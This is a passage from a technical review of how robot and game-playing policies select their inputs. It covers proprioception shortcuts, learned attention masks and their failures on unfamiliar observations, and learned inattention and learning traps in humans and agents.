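Whether the timing matters is less certain. The published algorithm bases the adjustment on the average ρ of a batch of 128 examples, which varies much less than ρ for a single example, so part of the benefit may come from slowing proprioceptive learning in general. The formula also multiplies the gradient by λ(1 − ρ), so a small λ should give the strongest adjustment, but Lu and colleagues describe it as too weak. Both points make the method harder to interpret, but they don't undermine the measured success rates.

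### Why studies of proprioception disagree

Lu and colleagues tried to explain why the developers of two earlier robot policies reached conflicting conclusions about proprioception. HPT's developers found that combining it with vision clearly improved performance, while Octo's developers found that policies with proprioception seemed generally worse. When Lu and colleagues trained Octo further on four simulated tasks, it averaged 83% with vision alone, 73% with both inputs, and 90% with both inputs and GAP. Adding proprioception therefore hurt or helped Octo depending on how the model was trained.

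Where the input enters the network also matters. Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared five ways of giving π0.5 its current state, using the same training data and tests. Across 45 simulated tasks, the success rate was 54.6% without the state and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it. Only the best version, which writes the state into the instruction as text, was clearly better than leaving the state out. *Think Proprioceptively* (2026) likewise found a benefit only from a text-like encoding. In its tests, feeding the state to the part that produces actions made no difference, and passing it to the vision-language model through a small network made performance worse, though Zhao, Chen and colleagues found a small gain from a similar design.

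The kind of test probably explains more of the disagreement than the design does. Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested new episodes from the training conditions, where adding the current state raised average success by at most 3 points on the 45 simpler tasks and 6 points on the 20 with several stages. The pen-picking robot was tested at a new table height, where it never succeeded with the state as an input but nearly always succeeded without it. A benchmark without such changes can show a small benefit from an input that causes complete failure when conditions change.

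### A starting pose that decides which hand to use

In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) studied a simulated humanoid that had to pick up an apple with the appropriate hand. In their first dataset, the robot started in one pose when the apple was on the left and in another when it was on the right. When the apple was in the centre, the robot could start in either pose. The trained policy tended to choose a hand by its starting pose instead of by the apple's position.

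They then collected a dataset with eight starting poses, each paired equally often with an apple on the left and on the right. Average success over six test poses rose from 6% to 63% for a policy with one head camera, and from 14% to 73% for one that also had wrist cameras. The new dataset had about as many demonstrations as the previous one, so the gain came from the wider range of poses and from breaking the link between the pose and the apple's side.

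Some dependence on the robot's own pose remained. From one pose, a policy reached with its right hand in seven of eight attempts even though the apple was on the left. When Jung and Park set two right-arm joints to their values from a similar pose that didn't cause the problem, the robot used its right hand in none of four attempts. Making the opposite change in that second pose raised right-hand attempts from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7. Changing two other joints had almost no effect.

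These tests moved the actual arm, so they changed the camera images as well as the joint readings. In a separate test from the same problem pose, blanking the right wrist camera cut right-hand attempts from 97% to 41%. The images therefore provide part of the cue, so removing the joint readings alone might not correct the robot's behavior. The study covers one task, one robot and one family of policies, and some of its comparisons use fewer than ten attempts.

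### Removing the input, adding noise or rebalancing

Removing an input makes sense when the remaining inputs show everything the task needs and don't allow the same shortcut. The drone's remaining inputs didn't meet the second condition, because its velocity revealed its last command. One of Lu and colleagues' tasks doesn't meet the first, because the robot has to push an object to a fixed spot hidden from the camera behind a wall. The arm's position was a legitimate guide to that spot. A vision-only policy succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 74% for GAP and 79% for a policy trained with proprioception randomly hidden.

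Removing proprioception can also do damage that doesn't show up in the training score. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a small policy without proprioception matched the recorded movements about as accurately as one that had it. When it acted on its own, it succeeded on 18% of the LIBERO Object tasks and 2% of the Long ones. When the researchers restarted its failed runs just before the grasp, the policy with proprioception completed 94% of them, so most were still recoverable. Zhao, Lu and colleagues found no such loss on LIBERO with π0, which averaged 94.5% without proprioception and 93.8% with it. Deciding whether to remove proprioception therefore requires running both versions, since neither the error on demonstrations nor another model's result is enough to tell whether removal will hurt.

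Adding noise to an input is a better choice when the input helps with precision but its exact value may shift later. The noise makes the input less reliable in training, so the network has to use the camera images more. Zhao, Lu and colleagues added up to 5 cm of error to the height reading, then tested on tables 8 cm lower and 10 cm higher than the training table. With wide wrist cameras, the policy trained with noise succeeded 63% of the time at the new heights. Training on demonstrations at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm gave only 12% success, perhaps because every height reading in them was still accurate. Noise is easy to try, but removing the height reading worked better in that task, with 98% success.

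A policy can keep copying past actions even when training adds noise to its inputs or randomly removes some of them. Lee replaced the drone's velocity and last command with their average values in half of the training frames. The policy still followed the last command when it was available, and it completed 16% of missions.

Rebalancing is appropriate when the task needs the input but training gives it too much influence. If the demonstrations include cases where the robot's state doesn't predict the right action, a designer can give those cases more weight or use a method such as GAP. If they don't, the designer has to collect them. Jung and Park's policy succeeded 30% of the time from one starting pose, and adding demonstrations from two nearby poses raised this to 75%. When a policy copies its past actions, the informative cases are the moments when the action changes, and *Keyframe-Focused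 Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) gives these more weight. Lee tried a version of this on the drone, but the policy still copied its past actions and again completed 16% of missions.

Demonstrations alone never show an agent what to do when its own last action was wrong, so DAgger adds expert corrections for those cases. In Wen and colleagues' tests, 1,000 corrections raised the walker's reward from 592 to 2,170, close to the expert's. Lee's drone completed none of its missions before the corrections, 21% after one round, and only 13% after two. In situations the drones reached themselves, their commands still differed from the expert's by about 0.5 m/s.

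## Selectors that fail on unfamiliar observations

A policy that chooses its inputs at every step can fail by choosing the wrong ones. The fixed mask that Senapati and Hanna trained can't fail this way, because its weights stay the same whatever the agent observes. But some tasks need a selector that responds to the current observation. For example, a taxi's destination matters only once the passenger is aboard. Horsch and colleagues point out that such a selector is a learned function, usually a neural network, and may not work on observations unlike those in its training. If the cup robot's selector learned to pick out cups on a bare table, it may pick out the pattern of a new tablecloth instead. The policy then receives the wrong inputs and can fail, even if it would have acted correctly on the right ones. All the sensors still work, unlike when an agent's sensors are shuffled or lost.

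### What a mask depends on

Suppose an observation has n parts, x₁ to xₙ, such as patches of a picture, and one of them changes. The effect on the mask depends on how the agent computes it:

| Kind of mask | Form | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | mᵢ | Nothing |
| Computed from the whole observation | Mᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) | Every mask value |
| Computed from pairs | M(xᵢ, xⱼ) | Only the values for pairs that include the changed part |

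If the mask is computed from the whole observation, a new lamp in the corner of the image can make the selector drop the cup. A mask computed from pairs of patches bases each decision on only two patches, so the lamp can't affect whether information from the gripper's patch is combined with information from the cup's. With 64 patches there are 4,096 such decisions, and changing one patch can alter at most 127 of them.

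This limits how far a local change can spread through the selector, although the selector can still misjudge the pairs that include the lamp. The protection is much weaker if the lighting alters every patch, because every pair is then unfamiliar.

### Ten patches of a racetrack

AttentionAgent, a car-racing agent built by Tang and colleagues, was an early test of how far a learned selector can generalise. It selects ten of 529 image patches and passes only their positions to the network that drives the car. Gradient descent can't easily train this top-ten selection, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which evaluates 256 sets of weights at a time and moves towards those that score best.

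They then altered the surroundings without retraining the agent, and did the same in a second game, where an agent dodges fireballs and earns a point for every step it survives. The table compares its average scores over 100 episodes with those of two other agents. One learned from whole pictures with the algorithm PPO. The other, a "world model" agent, acts on a compressed version of each picture. It learned to compress pictures by reconstructing them.

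| Change | AttentionAgent | PPO | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, unaltered | 914 | 865 | 901 |
| Road and grass colours shifted | 866 | 505 | 655 |
| Black bars at both sides | 900 | 615 | 166 |
| Red blob in the background | 898 | 855 | 446 |
| Fireballs, unaltered | 1,125 | – | 959 |
| Higher walls | 934 | – | 243 |
| Different floor texture | 1,120 | – | 218 |
| Floating text | 1,035 | – | 240 |

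Tang and colleagues suggest that the world model did badly because reconstructing a picture requires details that the task doesn't. They also acknowledge that their changes suit attention-based methods, since the road and the fireballs stayed largely the same.

AttentionAgent failed when videos replaced the grass. In one test, it stopped driving and attended to a cat with a white belly. Tang and Ha show that it also failed with footage of an arcade game. When random noise replaced the background, every patch the agent selected was noise, and its average score fell to −58. Under the game's scoring, that means it covered about 4% of the track if the episodes ran for the full 1,000 steps.

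AttentionAgent compares its patches in pairs, so the match between two road patches doesn't depend on the background. But it keeps only the ten highest-ranked patches, so a striking background patch can displace one showing the edge of the road, even though the road still looks the same. The driving network can't correct the mistake, because it receives the positions of the patches without their contents.

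Training from scratch on the noisy background helped only partly. The average score was 452 when the agent kept five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. Keeping more patches seems to have made the agent less vulnerable to a poor selector, though scores varied widely between episodes.

AttentionAgent can also fail when its selector picks the right kind of patch. When Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane beside the real one, the car crossed over and drove on the fake lane. The selector had learned to find lanes, but training had never required it to tell one lane from another.

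### When attention drifts to the scenery

*Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a selection failure that develops during a drive. The researchers trained an agent to follow the right-hand lane on one map of Duckietown, a driving simulator, then tested it on that map and nine others with different routes and scenery. Its performance dropped significantly on several of the other maps.

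To find out which parts of the picture the agent used, they trained a second network after the driving policy was finished. For each picture, this network computes a mask m, and its training minimises

½‖π(m ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α‖m‖₁

The first term penalises any difference between the driving commands for the masked picture and those for the original picture s. The second penalises large masks, and α sets the strength of that penalty. The resulting masks mostly kept the white line at the road's edge and the dashed yellow line in the middle.

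On two unfamiliar maps, the car had to turn left at a corner surrounded by grass and a lake, a situation that never occurred on the training map. The mask gradually moved from the white line to the grass and the lake, which Shi and colleagues call attention shift, and the car got stuck.

This result has two possible explanations. The driving policy may have begun to rely on the scenery, or the network that computes the mask may have failed on unfamiliar images. That network is also a learned selector, so it has the same weakness as the selectors it is meant to explain.

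In another of their tests, the same policy scored higher with masked pictures than with full ones on nine of the ten maps, which suggests that scenery did interfere with the driving. The exception was one of the two maps with the difficult corner, where a mask that had moved to the lake would have hidden the line the policy needed.

Shi and colleagues also made several masks for the same policy by varying α. On the training map, they measured the share of the lane markings that each mask kept and the share of the background it removed. The product of these two shares accounted for 50% to 76% of the variation in driving scores on four maps. On its own, the share of background removed accounted for less than 9%, because a mask can score well on that measure by hiding the lane markings too.

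A similar drift occurs in current robot policies. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared where a policy's attention went just before events such as a grasp, in successful attempts and in one class of failures. In the failures, attention was weaker on the target object and the gripper and stronger on the background. The comparison doesn't establish whether the drift caused the failures.

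### Learning a pixel mask from reward

In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023) trained a selector as part of the agent. The selector is a small three-layer network that computes a soft mask for the pixels from the picture. Each mask value depends only on the 7-by-7 block of pixels around it, so a new lamp can't change the mask over a distant cup. The network adds only about 0.2% to the agent's parameters and learns from the critic's loss, without a separate training signal.

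If the mask hides a pixel that the critic needs, its predictions get worse, so training makes the pixel visible again. Training does much less to hide an irrelevant pixel that always looks the same. Grooten and colleagues therefore blend training images half and half with random photographs. The same situation then appears against many backgrounds with the same correct value, so dimming the background makes the critic's predictions more consistent.

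They trained agents on six simulated control tasks with plain scenery and tested them with unfamiliar videos in the background, which also hid the ground. The table gives average returns over the six tasks, where the maximum is 1,000:

| | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Without blended photographs | 175 | 183 |
| With blended photographs | 481 | 664 |

The mask made almost no difference unless the selector was trained on many different backgrounds, and even then the benefit depended on the task. The masked agent scored 431 points higher than the unmasked one at catching a ball in a cup, but slightly lower at walking.

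The agent with both the mask and the photographs scored 865 in the plain scenes and 863 with easier videos that left the ground visible. It scored 664 with the harder videos, and 459 in a test that also changed the camera angle and the agent's colour. Blended photographs vary the background but not the viewpoint, so the last test differed most from what the selector had learned to handle.

The agent's score depended heavily on how the training images were altered. When Grooten and colleagues passed the images through random filters instead of blending them with photographs, the agent scored 156 on the harder videos, lower than with no alteration. A third technique, which requires someone to set colour thresholds for each environment, scored 751 on the same videos but only 313 in the test with moving cameras. It also occasionally produced completely black masks that hid everything the agent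 needed.

They also trained a real robot arm to move its camera towards a red dot on a screen. Near the end of each attempt, the masked agent earned 1.95 points per step against the plain background and 0.74 when videos played behind the dot. The best of the other agents earned 0.47 with the videos. The mask clearly helped, but the masked agent still lost most of its reward when the videos played.

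### Masking connections instead of pixels

Horsch and colleagues' alternative puts the selector inside the policy network, where it decides which parts of the picture may exchange information. They adapted it from a method by Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, for predicting how objects affect one another. It works as follows:

1. An image network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each labelled with its position.
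2. In each attention layer, the policy computes a probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ + β) for every pair of vectors i and j. Here qᵢ and kⱼ are learned functions of the two vectors, and β sets how many connections start open. It then draws a 0 or a 1 with that probability.
3. Vector i takes in a weighted average of the vectors whose draw was 1. The others contribute nothing.
4. A final layer, masked in the same way, combines the vectors into one, from which the policy chooses its action.

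In ordinary attention, every vector gets at least a small weight. Lei and colleagues explain that these weights are a poor guide to which inputs matter, because a model can predict well as long as the right input has some weight, and an irrelevant input may have more. Ignoring every input below a threshold might therefore remove the right one. Drawing a 0 or 1 for each connection instead can close it completely, and a penalty on open connections pushes training to close those the model doesn't need.

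With several layers, closing a direct connection isn't enough. Suppose that in the first layer the cup's vector takes in information from the lamp's, and in the second the gripper's vector takes in information from the cup's. No layer connects the lamp to the gripper, yet information about the lamp can reach it through the cup. If M¹ and M² are the matrices of draws in the two layers, the matrix

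A = (M² + I)(M¹ + I)

counts every route from one vector to another. The identity matrix I is there because each vector also carries its own contents forward. In the example, the entry of A for lamp to gripper is 1, although it is 0 in both M¹ and M².

Horsch and colleagues add a loss that controls the total number of paths to the final output:

L = (α − paths / μ)²

where μ is the largest possible number of paths and α is the share the designer wants to keep open. Their main experiments use α = 0.05. This doesn't mean that the policy uses 5% of the picture, because paths multiply from layer to layer. With two attention layers and a final combining layer, keeping about 37% of the connections in each leaves roughly 5% of the paths, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05.

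The same sparsity restricts the selector. In the first layer, each decision depends on only two feature vectors, though neighbouring vectors may cover overlapping parts of the picture. Later decisions depend on vectors that already contain information from elsewhere. If the first layer passed on little information, fewer unfamiliar details can disturb these later decisions. A mask computed from the whole picture has no such restriction. Each value of MaDi's mask depends only on nearby pixels, although Horsch and colleagues treat it as a whole-picture mask. Sparse attention can also compare distant parts of the picture.

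### Results on unseen game levels

Horsch and colleagues tested this on ten games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels. Levels of the same game differ in layout, colours and background but share the same rules. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and the researchers then tested it on 100 levels it had never seen. They compared plain attention, plain attention with a pixel mask like MaDi's, and sparse attention. The table gives the average return on unseen levels over ten random seeds, with standard errors:

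| Game | Plain attention | Pixel mask | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 11.32 ± 2.14 | 11.96 ± 1.16 | 21.61 ± 0.87 |
| Chaser | 2.71 ± 1.16 | 2.25 ± 0.43 | 8.73 ± 0.42 |
| Climber | 5.71 ± 0.56 | 5.54 ± 0.31 | 6.76 ± 0.20 |
| Coinrun | 8.42 ± 0.15 | 8.21 ± 0.12 | 8.84 ± 0.10 |
| Dodgeball | 3.85 ± 0.69 | 4.86 ± 0.38 | 10.95 ± 0.30 |
| Fruitbot | 30.07 ± 0.21 | 29.61 ± 0.18 | 30.74 ± 0.20 |
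| Heist | 2.62 ± 0.23 | 2.74 ± 0.16 | 4.12 ± 0.23 |
| Leaper | 8.88 ± 0.07 | 8.39 ± 0.32 | 9.11 ± 0.09 |
| Maze | 4.88 ± 0.29 | 4.49 ± 0.25 | 5.41 ± 0.18 |
| Starpilot | 36.69 ± 1.21 | 38.43 ± 1.32 | 46.38 ± 0.89 |

Sparse attention had a higher average than plain attention in every game. The gap was more than four times its standard error in bigfish, chaser, dodgeball, heist and starpilot. In maze and climber it was less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The pixel mask did better than plain attention in four games and worse in six, but none of these differences reached two standard errors.

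The unseen-level scores also reflect how well each agent learned the training levels:

| Game | Levels | Plain attention | Pixel mask | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | Training | 5.33 | 6.81 | 13.24 |
| Dodgeball | Unseen | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 |
| Maze | Training | 5.78 | 6.34 | 9.77 |
| Maze | Unseen | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 |

In dodgeball, the sparse agent kept 83% of its training return on unseen levels, compared with 72% for plain attention and 71% for the pixel mask. It was also far ahead on the training levels, so better generalisation accounts for only part of its lead on unseen ones. The masked agent lost about the same share of its return in dodgeball as the agent with no mask, although Horsch and colleagues attribute the pixel mask's inconsistent results to a selector that doesn't generalise.

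Plain attention was also a weak baseline in some games. On unseen chaser levels, an ordinary convolutional network scored 6.12, more than twice plain attention's score but less than sparse attention's. Horsch and colleagues say tuning the settings for each game might narrow such gaps.

Their more direct evidence about the selectors comes from attention maps in dodgeball, where the agent must avoid walls, enemies and thrown balls. On a training level, the agent with the pixel mask attended mainly to its surroundings, along with some features of the layout. On an unseen level, it still attended to its surroundings, but also to areas with no apparent relevance. The sparse agent attended to areas near itself on both levels. This fits their explanation, but the maps are individual examples, and attention doesn't necessarily show everything a policy uses.

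### Why a maze leaves little to ignore

In dodgeball, an agent can usually choose its next move from what is nearby. In a maze, the right move at a junction may depend on a distant wall, because two corridors can look identical near the junction even though one is blocked at the far end. The wall that matters also differs from junction to junction. A selector that removes distant parts of the picture therefore removes information the agent needs.

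The sparse agent nevertheless earned 9.77 of a possible 10 on the training mazes. Memorisation could explain this, because identifying one of 200 levels takes less than 8 bits of information. A few distinctive details would let the agent recognise the maze and repeat a learned route. Such details don't help in a new maze, where the agent scored little better than plain attention.

When Horsch and colleagues varied α, every level of sparsity they tried improved results on unseen dodgeball levels, but the benefit in maze was much smaller. They expect performance to fall in any game once α is too low, because the mask then removes necessary information and the policy has to rely on details specific to the training levels. At α = 0, the target is a policy that receives no input. Lei and colleagues reached this extreme when too strong a penalty closed every connection in their model. They avoided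 it by reducing the number of paths only while the prediction error was no higher than a fully connected model's.

A wide range of α values worked well in Horsch and colleagues' tests, but they have no way to find the best value in advance. The training score isn't enough to choose α, since the maze agent scored almost perfectly in training but solved far fewer new levels.

### Selectors trained on other pictures

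A designer can also use a model pretrained on a much wider range of images as the selector. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) gives a pretrained object detector a short list of words, such as "robot", "cube" and "background". A second pretrained model outlines whatever the detector finds, and the policy receives one feature vector per outlined region. Neither model changes while the policy learns, so the selector can't adapt to accidental features of the training scenes, though the policy still has to learn which regions matter.

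Brown and Berseth report improving on earlier methods by 15% under easy changes, 66% under medium ones and 88% under the hardest, on eight simulated manipulation tasks with altered scenery, colours and lighting. A pretrained selector can still miss an object, but the new scenes are less likely to be unfamiliar to it. *DIVA* (2026) instead dims parts of the picture inside a vision-language-action model. In its examples from a real robot stacking cups, the model kept emphasising the right objects despite unfamiliar distractors and a new background.

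Even a selector that finds every object can remove something the policy will need. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2025) used an object detector to black out everything except the objects in Atari games. The resulting agents coped well with changed colours but remained vulnerable to changed rules. In *Riverraid*, where the player flies along a river, the mask removed the river. Agents with and without the mask scored about the same in the original game, at 7,939 and 7,849. When the river's shape was changed, they scored 2,904 and 6,689, probably because the masked agent had learned the river's usual course without being able to see the banks.

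## When an ignored input starts to matter

The cup robot that trained only with empty cups ignores a cup's contents. When its owner hands it a cup of tea, it has to learn that the contents now matter. Experience that an input was useless can slow this learning, an effect psychologists call learned inattention. A nearly closed mask has a similar effect in an artificial agent.

### How slowly a closed gate reopens

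In Senapati and Hanna's mask, each input has a weight w and a gate g = σ(θ). The update to w is proportional to g, and the update to θ is proportional to w·g(1 − g). When the gate falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the update to w becomes 50 times smaller and, for the same w, the update to θ becomes 25 times smaller. The input's effect on the output is w·g, so if w starts at zero, that effect initially grows 2,500 times more slowly than it would with a gate of 0.5.

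Suppose an input x with mean 0 and variance 1 was useless in training, and the right output is now x itself, so that w·g should rise to 1. With a step size of 0.01, the two updates imply these times to get halfway:

| Gate at the change | Weight at the change | Steps to get halfway |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 240 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 13,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 7,000 |
| 0.01 | −1 | 35,000 |

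In the third row, w·g is still below 0.03 after 10,000 steps, so someone watching the agent would see almost no progress. But w is growing throughout, and a larger w makes the gate open faster. By the halfway point, w is about 2.6 and the gate has opened to 0.19. In the last row, the leftover weight has the wrong sign, so the gate closes further, to 0.006, before it starts to open. A gate that starts at 0.001 takes about ten times as long as one that starts at 0.01.

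These times are for plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels much of the slowdown in w and θ, though a nearly closed gate still keeps w from having much effect on the output. The times are also predictions from the equations. Senapati and Hanna never made a suppressed variable relevant, but they did find that if a setting that sharpens the mask is too high, gradients can vanish and leave the mask sharp but wrong.

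A gate reopens only if the agent is still learning and its errors are correlated with the ignored input. If a hard mask sets g to exactly 0, both updates are zero and further training changes nothing. The same can happen without a mask. A rectified linear unit that outputs zero for every input passes no gradient back to its incoming weights, which is one way networks gradually lose the ability to learn. An agent whose weights are frozen after training can't reopen a gate, so the cup robot would handle its hundredth cup of tea just as it handled the first. A selector that responds to the current observation could still let the ignored input through, but only if it had learned to during training.

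### Learned inattention in people and animals

Psychologists have studied the same question through an effect called blocking. If an animal learns that a tone predicts a shock, and the tone then always comes with a light, the animal learns little about the light. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of such learning, explains this through prediction error. The strength of the light's link to the shock changes by

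ΔV_light = η(λ − V_tone − V_light)

where λ is the strength that predicts the shock fully and η is a learning rate. Once V_tone equals λ, there is no error left, and V_light stays at zero. The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed instead that animals learn to ignore the redundant cue. In terms of the mask, the first theory leaves the light with a weight of zero and an open gate, while the second closes the gate. The animal responds to the light in the same way in both cases, so the theories differ only in how fast it should learn about the light later.

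Psychologists at Indiana University tested this with 40 students who diagnosed invented diseases from lists of symptoms. The students first learned that symptom A meant disease 1. Symptom B then appeared with A, but the diagnosis stayed the same, so B was redundant. Finally, the students learned that A, B and C together meant disease 2 and that D, E and F together meant disease 4. They already knew D as a sign of disease 3, so the main difference between the two combinations was that B had earlier been redundant.

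The students diagnosed both combinations correctly 72.5% of the time. But when they saw B together with E or F, they chose disease 4 in 58.1% of cases and disease 2 in only 22.5%. They had learned much less about B than about the new symptoms. Familiarity alone did not explain this, because in a second experiment 56 students saw another symptom as often as B but without a diagnosis, and they later preferred its disease to B's by 55.4% to 24.1%.

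B also had an earlier link to disease 1, which might have interfered with learning or remembering its link to disease 2. Other researchers later ran an experiment in which interference and a change in processing predicted opposite outcomes, and the results supported a change in processing.

Mackintosh and a colleague had earlier found that rats learned more slowly about a blocked cue, but the effect may not extend to every kind of learning. In *Blocking in Rabbit Eyeblink Conditioning Is Not Due to Learned Inattention*, Allen, Padilla and Gluck (2002) attribute blocking in rabbits to error correction rather than learned inattention. Showing that an animal or a network doesn't respond to an input is therefore not enough to predict how hard it will be to learn about that input.

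An input can also become relevant because the task changes. In *The cost of selective attention in category learning*, Best, Yim and Sloutsky (2013) taught infants and adults a new visual category, then switched which features defined it. The adults did worse after the switch, while the infants showed no similar decline. *Learning-Induced Changes in Attentional Allocation during Categorization* describes work by Blair and Homa in which people trained on incomplete information developed habits of attention that made them perform even worse than people with no training.

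### Traps that keep the evidence away

The students received a correct diagnosis after every training case that tested what they had learned about B. An agent that learns from its own actions may never get such evidence. Rich and Gureckis (2015) studied this in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* with a beekeeping game. Players see a cartoon bee and decide whether to approach its hive. Most bees give honey, but those with one combination of two features, such as two legs and single wings, sting. A player who is stung may conclude that all two-legged bees are dangerous. The player then avoids them and so never discovers that the ones with double wings are friendly.

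Rich and Gureckis first simulated the game with ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point and approaching a dangerous one cost 5. The model fell into the trap when it learned which features to attend to and saw outcomes only for the bees it approached. Several changes removed the trap:

- When the model saw the outcome for every bee, it quickly reached the best possible score.
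- When it saw outcomes for randomly chosen bees, it also avoided the trap, even though it received no more feedback than the trapped model.
- When it could not change its attention, it came close to the best score by the end, but it took longer to learn to avoid the dangerous bees.

The trap therefore required both selective attention and feedback that depended on the model's own choices. Selective attention was not harmful in itself, since the model did poorly without it when given full feedback.

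They then ran the game with 101 people, using bees with four features. In a final test without feedback, people who had seen the outcome for every bee chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had seen outcomes only for the bees they approached. The second group's choices fitted a single-feature rule more closely than the first group's did, so they weren't simply guessing more. But their winnings were not significantly lower, partly because a few people with full feedback approached almost every bee and were often stung.

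In a study of 75 people, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2024) found that those who attended more selectively, especially early on, were more likely to fall into such a trap.

A trap becomes more damaging when the environment changes. Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, gave 214 adults a version of the game in which the dangerous combination of features changed without warning after 64 trials. For example, the danger might move from two-legged bees with single wings to two-legged bees with double wings. Half of the participants saw an outcome only when they approached a bee. Of these, 21 were avoiding all the bees whose status was about to change. None noticed the change, and 19 were still using the same rule 96 trials later. Of the people in this half who had learned the full two-feature rule, 69% noticed. In a further experiment,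 telling people to expect a change did not reduce this blindness.

Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, and approaching a dangerous one lost 3 points. Each block of 16 trials contained 12 friendly bees and 4 dangerous ones. Someone who avoided all two-legged bees approached 8 bees per block, all friendly, and earned 8 points both before and after the change. Their experience was identical in the two periods, so they couldn't have detected the change by any method of learning from it, however widely they spread their attention. Selective attention helps create the avoidance, but once the avoidance is complete, looking more carefully at the bees doesn't reveal the change.

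People whose one-feature rule led them to approach the newly dangerous bees were stung, and 67% of them noticed that something had changed. Most gave up their old rule, but most failed to learn the new one. Evidence that an agent has selected the wrong inputs doesn't necessarily show which input is missing.

### Why children miss less

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik gave children and adults a task with a similar trap. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure better, although they could lose rewards by exploring.

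Children may also notice more of what is in front of them. Neuroscience News' *Young Kids Avoid One Learning Trap That Often Snares Adults* reports an eye-tracking study in which adults quickly learned which objects on a screen mattered and focused on those, while 4- and 5-year-olds looked around the whole screen. When the task unexpectedly changed, the children noticed important things the adults had stopped looking at. Computational modelling of adults and children of this age suggests that poorer working memory and a greater interest in learning about the features both help children avoid learning traps.

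These two advantages address different problems. Wandering attention helps when the evidence is visible but the agent ignores it, as with the cup robot and the tea. Exploration helps when the agent's own choices keep the evidence from appearing, as in the bee game. An artificial agent may need help with both problems.

### When selection speeds recovery

Learned inattention has a drawback, but learning what to attend to can also speed up learning. In *Evolution of attention in learning*, Kruschke and Hullinger simulated the evolution of learners whose fitness was their lifetime accuracy. In some training environments, evolution favoured learners that learned where to direct their attention, because learning faster raised that accuracy.

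Blakeman and Mareschal (2020), in *Selective Particle Attention*, tested whether such learning helps a reinforcement learning agent after a change. Their agent keeps its features and its selection separate:

1. A pretrained image network, which never changes, turns each picture into 512 feature maps.
2. The agent keeps 250 guesses, called particles, about which of these maps are useful. Each particle marks every map with a 1 or a 0.
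3. For each particle, the agent predicts the reward using only the marked maps. It then draws a new set of 250 from the old ones, favouring those that predicted well.
4. The average of the particles, scaled to sum to 1, gives the weight of each map. The policy acts on the weighted maps.

In one task, the agent saw pictures from three categories, such as leopards, faces and footballs, and had to pick the one that earned a reward. The rewarded category was chosen again at random every 50 trials. Over 20 sets of categories, the agent always did better than a version that gave all 512 feature maps equal weight. It also adapted when Blakeman and Mareschal froze the policy's network and let only the selection change. With the leopards, faces and footballs, it came close to an ideal player who picks whichever category was last rewarded. A frozen policy can therefore recover if its selector keeps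 learning from rewards and the network can already use the newly selected features.

The other task was a video game in which the agent caught falling shapes, only one of which earned a reward. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers changed the rewarded shape. In another version, where all objects looked alike, they changed the appearance of every object at the same point. The selective agent's score fell sharply when the reward changed, but it recovered faster than an agent with a fixed random selection of maps. When the objects' appearance changed, the selective agent's score dropped only slightly and soon recovered.

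The comparison with attending to everything is much weaker. In the game with the changed reward, the agent that used every map showed no sign of learning even before the change, so it had no performance to recover. This may be partly because its inputs were so small. The weights had to sum to 1, so this agent multiplied every map by 1/512, or about 0.002. Small multipliers slow learning, as the gate calculation shows, although the optimisers in these experiments would have corrected some of this. A fairer test would give the unselective agent inputs of normal size and enough training to master the original task. The results come from five random seeds, and they are better evidence that an agent can quickly reselect among good existing features than that selection helps in general.

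### The price of keeping inputs available

The simplest remedy for a closed gate is to set a minimum mask value, f. If the mask value is f + (1 − f)σ(θ), it can never fall below f. In the earlier example, however far the gate had closed, an input whose weight starts at zero gets halfway to its correct effect within about 7,000 steps with f = 0.1 and within about 770 steps with f = 0.3.

A floor also lets useless inputs through. Suppose 40 independent distractors, each with variance 1, have leftover weights of 0.5. At a floor of 0.1 they add 0.1 to the variance of the output, and at 0.3 they add 0.9. Training would gradually reduce those weights, but the agent loses some of the protection the mask was meant to provide. A floor doesn't help an agent that has stopped learning.

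Another remedy is to try ignored inputs occasionally. In Blakeman and Mareschal's game, each particle has a 1% chance of being redrawn at every update of the selection after the first. Redrawn particles favour the maps that are most active in the current pictures. Without this step, a map that no particle marked could never return to the selection, just as a gate at exactly zero can't reopen. With their settings, a redrawn particle has at least a 37% chance of marking any given map, so on average about one particle tries each ignored map per update.

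An agent can't judge a new input selection fairly until its policy has learned to use it, which takes time. Blakeman and Mareschal therefore updated the selection only once every 1,000 training steps in the game, which made learning more stable but limited how quickly the agent could respond to a change. De Haan and colleagues' policies avoided much of this delay because they had already trained under many random masks.

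Hiding the inputs an agent prefers can also push it to use others. Rich and Gureckis simulated this in the bee game by hiding one random feature on a quarter of the trials. After 4 blocks of learning, the model did worse than one that always saw every feature, but after 20 blocks it did better because it had spread its attention more widely. People may be harder to help than the model. In a series of experiments in *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), people still fell into the trap despite several interventions that should have reduced it.

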